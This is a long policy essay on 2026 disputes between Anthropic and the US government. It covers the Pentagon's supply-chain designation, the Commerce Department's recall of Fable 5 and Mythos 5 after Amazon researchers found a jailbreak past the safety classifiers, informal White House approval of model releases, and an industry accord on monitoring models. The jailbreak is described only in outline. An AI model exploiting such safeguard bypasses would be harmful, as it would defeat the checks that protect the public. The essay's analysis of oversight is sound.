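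The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Department little in the near term, and the dispute was mainly over who would decide what Claude could be used for later.

Companies ordinarily lose customers whose terms they refuse, and the Department could hardly run its procurement if courts treated every such loss as retaliation. But Hegseth's order also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage because Anthropic's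 reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. That is a fair point about Anthropic, but a smaller supplier watching the dispute might not expect to survive the same treatment.

### Testing Wang's division of authority

Wang would let developers decide whether to release dangerous capabilities, and let the organisation using the model decide on particular actions. His worked examples all come from business: sending documents to an outside firm, changing a live computer system and granting temporary access rights. This weakens the support his view seems to give the Pentagon. He is affiliated with a company, Ond Holdings, and the paper builds on his own earlier proposal for approving and recording AI agents' actions. He acknowledges that these ties could bias him towards giving users the final say.

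Wang's main criterion is that authority should go to whoever bears the consequences. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account loses the money and perhaps the customer. When an army attacks the wrong building, its commanders may face an inquiry and its soldiers may be in danger, but the people inside bear most of the harm. People under mass surveillance may never learn of it. Anthropic bears even fewer of these consequences than the Department does, so the criterion favors the Department over Anthropic but doesn't justify giving either final authority.

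Two other criteria favour the Department more clearly. It knows the circumstances of an operation, while Anthropic cannot see the prompts. The Department also buys from several developers, so its own approval rules can apply to all their models, whereas Anthropic's terms cover only Claude.

Wang also wants a record of each action that will stand up to later scrutiny. But a military can classify all its records, however good they are, and the family of someone killed in an air strike usually cannot request them as a hospital's regulator can request a file. The criterion therefore helps only if an inspector or a congressional committee can read the record and act on it.

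Wang ranks developers first in knowledge of a model's dangers. This ranking supports Anthropic's position on weapons more than its position on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably identify a target is a question about the model, even though the Department runs its own tests. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rests largely on a view of law and democracy, subjects in which it has no special expertise.

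Wang's last criterion, which he wrote with AI laboratories in mind, is to avoid concentrating power. In this case, the US government was a major customer that could also exclude a supplier from defence work, and in June it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Moving final authority from Anthropic to the Department would disperse power only if someone outside the executive branch could check the Department.

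Wang proposes "layered dual control" for cases where both the model's dangers and the user's circumstances matter. Military use is such a case, but he does not say who prevails when the developer and the user disagree. His distinction still helps to separate two things Anthropic wanted. One was a limit, agreed in advance, on a whole type of use. This resembles a judgement about what the model is fit for, which Wang would leave to the developer. The other was to rule on exceptions by telephone during an operation. That is a decision about a particular action, which he would leave to the user. On this reading, Anthropic was entitled to refuse the use of Claude in autonomous weapons but not to supervise individual missions.

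The Department would then decide on each mission, and Congress would be the obvious body to question it. Under § 3252, Hegseth had to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures, and the California court noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

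## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

The Pentagon could exclude Claude from military work, but most of Anthropic's other customers could keep using it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order with a much wider effect. It required Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals, and within hours the company had cut off every user. This recall (the withdrawal of a model that users already have) lasted until 1 July. A customer sued over it, but the lawsuit ended before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

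### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners who defend computer networks, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. Much of its protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

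Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with Anthropic to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic said nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. It expected narrower jailbreaks to turn up. No law required the government to approve Fable 5's release, but an unnamed source cited by Daily Sabah said it had done so after this testing.

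Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, found a way past the safeguards within days. They found it almost by accident while stress-testing the new model, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). By Friday 12 June, senior officials in Washington knew about it.

### Two accounts of one Friday

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports an administration official's claim that officials spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In his account, the order was a reluctant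 last resort against a company that had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had heard nothing about such a threat before. Amodei then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

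At 1 p.m., Anthropic received an informal demand with a ninety-minute deadline, which it could lawfully refuse. The deadline passed almost three hours before any legal order existed. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent a letter at 5:21 p.m. that took effect at once and legally required Anthropic to comply. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

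Both accounts may be partly true. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, which could account for "hours" of requests but not for requests made early in the day. If talks began in the morning, Anthropic's source left them out. In both accounts, the requests and the order came on the same day. Calling the order a last resort is reasonable only if the flaw was too dangerous to leave open over a weekend.

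### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's staff. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and a mistake could have led to prosecution, so it cut off access for everyone.

The department's power over exports therefore extended, in effect, to the domestic market. The department never had to show that it could ban Fable 5 for Americans, because Anthropic could not comply with the order without cutting them off too. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have built a nationality check for at least its business customers, so the lack of notice contributed as much to the recall as the wording of the order did.

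Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute is one of the few outside bodies able to assess how dangerous the models were.

### How serious the flaw was

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the government's evidence as purely verbal and the jailbreak as narrow. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the report showed Fable 5 finding a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

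Anthropic's later account is slightly less reassuring because it adds that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

Sacks described a cyber weapon while Anthropic described routine bug-finding, and hardly anyone outside the dispute had seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, had read the researchers' paper because Anthropic sent it to her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behaviour described in the paper is ordinary defensive work and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. She had previously helped renegotiate an international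 agreement whose 2013 controls on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered defenders as well.

Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. By her account, her colleagues had not read the paper. Their letter is good evidence of how much defenders wanted the models back, but it offers little evidence about the flaw. Moussouris's judgement is better informed because she had read the paper, though Anthropic chose her to read it.

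The best argument for the government is that it could not know on 12 June how much the bypass might let an attacker do. Other models could reproduce what Amazon had demonstrated, but a more determined attacker might have gone further, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the abilities of Mythos 5 from the public. A shutdown of a few weeks is also much easier to undo than a successful attack on a power grid.

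But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, recalling Fable 5 prevented very little. This is the marginal-risk argument from Anthropic's own safety policy, and it has the same weakness here. Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic's description of this flaw, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which is a major limitation.

The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was also worried because Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic told a news outlet that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. If China was the real concern, Anthropic spent two weeks responding to claims about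 a jailbreak that was not the government's main reason for the order.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not restore Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners. He kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

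For four days, a cabinet secretary decided which organisations could use a commercial product, using a list he could change at will. Organisations left off the list had no stated criteria to meet or process for applying.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

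In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own list is more specific:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government evaluators will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
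- When someone finds a significant jailbreak, Anthropic will investigate it quickly, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- Anthropic will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for its tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says these commitments combine existing work with new proposals, so the order did not produce all of them. It is unclear what would happen if the company broke one, though the most likely sanction is another letter.

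Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But it interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers had reached that view of the old safeguards before Lutnick ordered the recall.

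The new classifier is a plausible reason for allowing Fable 5 back, but it explains less about the decision on Mythos 5, which Anthropic deliberately offers with fewer safeguards. Even after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so the government evidently kept some of the control that the order had given it.

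### The law behind the letter

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

A new rule normally takes time because an agency has to publish a draft and consider comments. The bureau can act faster with a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

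The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows an "is informed" letter when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

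The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns spies in listed countries, while the order applied to every foreign national. A Canadian programmer needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern.

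### Whether using a hosted model is an export

On 15 June, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, judged the legal authority plausible, but he had only Anthropic's description of the order. Bloomberg published the letter itself the next day.

His view depends on what the government was controlling. The case is strongest for the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the flaw. A second theory is that a model's answers can be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks. That would cover only some answers, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution against filters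 that don't work.

The third and broadest theory treats any use of the running model as an export. Rozenshtein thought this was far from clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, goes further and calls it "a considerable stretch", at least for foreigners inside the United States. It argues that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but learns nothing about the weights, the architecture or the code. The bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

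Commerce could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which would be awkward for the company in court. The Harvard essay counters that a determined engineer can likewise reconstruct some of an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

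The essay's argument is stronger. The bureau itself said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on these opinions widely. The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

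Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both regard the weights as the easiest thing to control and doubt that ordinary use is an export. They differ mainly over the second theory. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers could justify some controls, while the essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

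### What a court could have reviewed

Someone who thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set the decision aside if the agency ignored the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that kind of review, but a challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

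The second argument is hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made it after the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because the company was unlikely to show that the department had clearly violated the statute. Under that test, a challenge could fail even if the judge thought that access to Fable 5 probably isn't an export.

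These limits protect the government most where its case was weakest, in the central factual dispute over how dangerous Amazon's finding was. The exemption keeps that kind of question from judges. A court could more easily have considered whether officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, because a retaliation claim rests on the Constitution. Some evidence supported such a claim. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. But Hegseth did not sign the order, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act.

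Anthropic did not bring such a case, although as the recipient of the letter it had the clearest right to sue. It called the order a misunderstanding, complied, and sent people to Washington. Negotiation probably looked faster than litigation, and the company would need the department's goodwill for its next model. Those were sensible commercial reasons, but they gave the company best placed to challenge the order a strong interest in staying out of court.

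### Legion's lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the order injured it and that a court could repair the injury. The government could have objected that it had given Legion no orders and that Anthropic had cut Legion off. But Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The order also applied directly to some of its developers, who were Canadians working in Canada. A customer with only American staff would have had a weaker case,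 because its loss would have come from Anthropic's inability to tell users apart.

On the merits, Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. It also argued that a model's output, like books and films, counts as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade sanctions. The second argument was probably weaker, because that protection is in a different statute from the one used to issue the order.

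*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Lutnick had withdrawn the order a week after Legion filed suit, and that Legion had dropped its claims. The case ended without a ruling, leaving open who may contest such an order and whether this one was legal.

Legion could have tried to continue the case, but the government would probably have called it moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, recounts that the government made this argument in an export-control suit over files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department had stopped regulating them. American courts do not always accept the argument, because otherwise an agency could avoid a ruling by pausing a policy and bringing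 it back later. Legion could have quoted Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he claimed the right to change the controls again. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for a test case.

### What the encryption cases left undecided

A dispute that began in the early 1990s ended in a similar way. The US government then treated strong encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence because foreigners could read the published code. He sued in 1995, arguing that the code was speech and that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

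A federal judge in California agreed with him. While the case continued, the government moved encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's export rules, and she found the new rules unconstitutional too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not get prompt review in court.

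The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the court sent the case back. In 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of it, after the government had said it would not enforce the remaining restrictions against Bernstein. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding. In a separate case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, did hold that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left a lower court to apply that principle to the new rules.

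The panel in *Bernstein* limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read to exchange ideas, and declined to say that all software is expressive. People often cite the case for the broader claim that code is speech, which it did not settle. A hosted model is even further from what the panel considered. Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's code or weights, so a foreign user can read only its answers, and no court in the encryption cases had to decide whether text that a machine writes on request is anyone's speech. It could be the speech of the company or of the user who requested it, or the user might have a right to receive it regardless of who the speaker is.

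The panel's procedural objections apply to the Fable 5 order better than its views on code. Lutnick also had wide discretion and no published deadline for restoring access, and a judge was unlikely to review the order promptly. If a future court decides that access to a model is protected, those features could invalidate an order like this one. Until then, they are only good reasons for Congress to write a different procedure.

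### The evidence, the standard and the reasons for lifting the order

The government told the public little about the order. Lutnick's first letter did not explain the security concern, and its text became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Journalists also revealed the second letter. The Next Web reported that the government had still not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, the day after Legion sued. Most of the technical detail came from Anthropic's two posts and from Moussouris. Outsiders could therefore study the case against the order much more closely than the case for it, which may make the order look worse than it was.

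The standard was even harder to find. Anthropic warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if the government applied the same test to everyone, halt new releases across the industry. Neither the letter nor the later statements said how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

1. how much they add to what existing tools can do
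2. how many kinds of attack they help with
3. how little work it takes to turn them into an attack
4. how easily other people could find them

Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first. The scheme is useful, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies under scrutiny would write the test. The government has not said it would be bound by the result.

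The reference to "diversion risks now presented" when the order was lifted implies that the risks had changed, but doesn't explain what they had been or what had reduced them. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. An executive order of 2 June had created only voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies, so a public model did not ordinarily need anyone's approval.

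This uncertainty did harm beyond one company. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, said it had shown itself willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly" take America's best models away from foreign users, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign hospital or bank choosing a supplier has to consider that this could happen again, and it cannot estimate how likely that is without knowing what triggered the order.

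Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably dangerous. On 12 June, Anthropic repeated that it wanted this power to exist under a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in criticising the procedure that week, but it had held the same position before the order.

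On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would justify lifting the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps the statute requires before controlling an emerging technology. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

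Those are the right questions, and two of the members who asked them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, belonged to the president's party. But individual members of Congress cannot make a cabinet secretary answer. A committee could have issued a subpoena, though enforcing one usually takes far longer than the 18 days the order lasted. Only the president could have overruled or dismissed Lutnick in that time.

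## Case-by-case federal approval of model releases in 2026

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market with a legal order, which Anthropic could at least have challenged in court. In the same months, White House officials also controlled who could use new models, just by asking the developers to hold them back. Anthropic and OpenAI complied, even though no statute gave the officials this power and the president signed an executive order in June disclaiming any licensing system.

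### The refusal to widen access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, in April 2026 and was sharing the model only with partners in Project Glasswing. Its hacking ability alarmed officials. When Anthropic wanted to admit more partners that spring, the White House refused, and the company did not add them.

thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter. He also thought Anthropic would have been unwise to find out what happened if it went ahead. By his account, the European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give access to its key firms, and Anthropic wanted to agree. An American refusal therefore affected whether European companies could search their own systems for flaws with the best available tool. thezvi could only guess whether officials were worried about security or annoyed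 with the Europeans.

The refusal was not legally binding, but it reversed a deployment decision, and no other body overturned the refusal. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, thought the refusal itself did little harm but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation and tend to favour well-connected companies.

The government already had a more orderly channel in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to thezvi, the tests were then for information only, so a poor result had no direct consequence. Officials could still use the results to decide which releases to oppose.

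### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back version, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary procedure. It was to have three parts:

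1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides this using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to any other trusted partner.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will have the model early.

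The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and distribute repairs. If a new model can find flaws that attackers could exploit, defenders can use the delay to fix them.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to design the procedure. The Commerce Department and the White House's cyber and science advisers were only to be consulted. This division of work was odd because Commerce already had the testing agreements.

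Under the executive order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order does not limit how long the model may stay with those partners before public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as ending with public release.

The order binds the agencies it names but does not oblige developers to take part. Under one clause, its section on models cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer could not go to court if officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30.

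Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could still release their models, JURIST reports. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant new institutions.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this a stark contradiction of the clause on licensing. Politically it was, but the legal conflict is weaker. The clause only prevents the order's section on models from authorising a licensing system. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

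### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

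OpenAI began the preview two days later. Its announcement was milder than Altman's message to staff. It described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which implied that officials were told who the customers were, not that they chose them. Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, because he had less reason to be diplomatic in private. In public he called the limited launch "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could.

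On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes these statements, treats the clearance as the point at which government approval became formal practice. "Formal" is too strong, because OpenAI had no application to file and no published standard to meet. But the lack of a formal process makes little difference to customers if a company still waits for officials to grant permission.

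None of this was part of the June order's procedure, which agencies were still designing. The two offices that made the request had only a consulting role in designing it. Under the order, the developer and the government would also have chosen the partners together, whereas Altman described the government approving them.

Lutnick's letter letting certain American institutions use Mythos 5 again was dated 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began. From then on, government-approved lists determined who could use the two competing companies' newest models. Anthropic could show excluded customers a legal order, but OpenAI had agreed to a request. A business left off OpenAI's list would have found it hard to sue anyone, because on paper OpenAI had made the decision itself.

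The practice soon spread beyond single launches. On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were dictating which organisations could have frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

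### Why a company agrees

A request can work as an order when the company knows what officials may do if it refuses. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for *d* days, and if it refuses, they will order the model off the market for *D* days with probability *q*. Counting only lost time, the developer should agree whenever *d* is less than *qD*, the number of days it can expect to lose by refusing.

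GPT-5.6 spent about 12 days in limited preview, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18. On those figures, refusing would have been the better choice unless the chance of an order was above two in three. But OpenAI could not have known either figure on 26 June, when the controls on Fable 5 were still in force with no end date, so *D* might have been months.

A day under recall also hurts a company more than a day of preview. During a preview, some customers have the product and the rest have never had it, whereas a recall takes it away from people who have built their work around it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had threatened criminal charges as well. Even a small chance of a recall order could therefore be enough to make a company agree to a preview.

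A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic "for hours to work with us" before imposing the export controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic disputes that account, but other developers would learn from the remark that officials regarded a refusal to cooperate as a reason to use compulsory powers.

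Companies could draw a similar lesson from the Pentagon dispute. Conner thinks OpenAI had both episodes in mind when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, but he infers this from the order of events and does not cite a threat to OpenAI. The company may also have agreed with officials that a short preview would reduce the risk, or wanted their goodwill for reasons unrelated to export controls. Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but not why it agreed to wait.

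The June order also encourages participation indirectly. As hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Participation is also commercially valuable because the government helps choose early partners. A bank that wants the newest model to test its defences may prefer a developer on good terms with Washington. The same newsletter cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations that American laboratories would probably take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later.

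This kind of pressure predates frontier AI. The R Street Institute's *Common Ground on Censorship* (2026), which supports two bills against government coercion of speech, notes that the Biden administration pressed social media companies to suppress content about the pandemic. Those companies were also formally free to refuse.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' sixty days ran out on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still not public in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

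The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had already lost access to Fable 5 once while evaluating it. A foreign evaluator that has never seen the rule cannot plan its work around it, and cannot tell whether a developer that withholds a model is following the framework or using it as an excuse.

Outsiders cannot tell what the framework obliges developers to do without seeing its text. The June order authorised only a voluntary framework, so any penalty for leaving it would presumably have to come from another law. Developers that have seen the document know more, but they may hesitate to criticise officials whose approval they need for their next model.

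Conner gives two hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse a secret list. They could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, which might help the Republicans shortly before an election. Or they could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders could not find out if it did. Several senators had written to the administration for information about the framework, but like the House members who wrote to Lutnick in June, they could not make it answer.

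### The September accord

On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out the four things each company promised to do:

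- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and make sure they do not break into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

Only the companies have duties under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

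The accord may be enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised these controls and did not provide them, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility, including companies' freedom to choose auditors who need no government licence. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

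Even if the commission enforced every promise, the accord would leave open who can stop a release. A company could run its controls well, hear from its auditor that a model was dangerous, and still decide for itself whether to release it. The board committee must ensure that problems are "remediated", which might include delaying a release, but the accord does not give it an explicit veto. OpenAI's foundation already has a committee that can stop a release. At Meta, the committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace on his own.

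The accord also leaves the government's powers unchanged, so a company can keep all four promises and still receive an export-control letter. Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether a bad one could be punished with an export ban like the one on Fable 5.

The accord also does not cover every developer. Microsoft, which is developing frontier models and has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, was not among the six signatories, and a laboratory founded next year would have made no commitments under it. Cato suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which would affect companies that never signed it, but someone would first have to bring a case. If courts did adopt that standard, smaller developers would be subject to rules that their largest competitors had negotiated.

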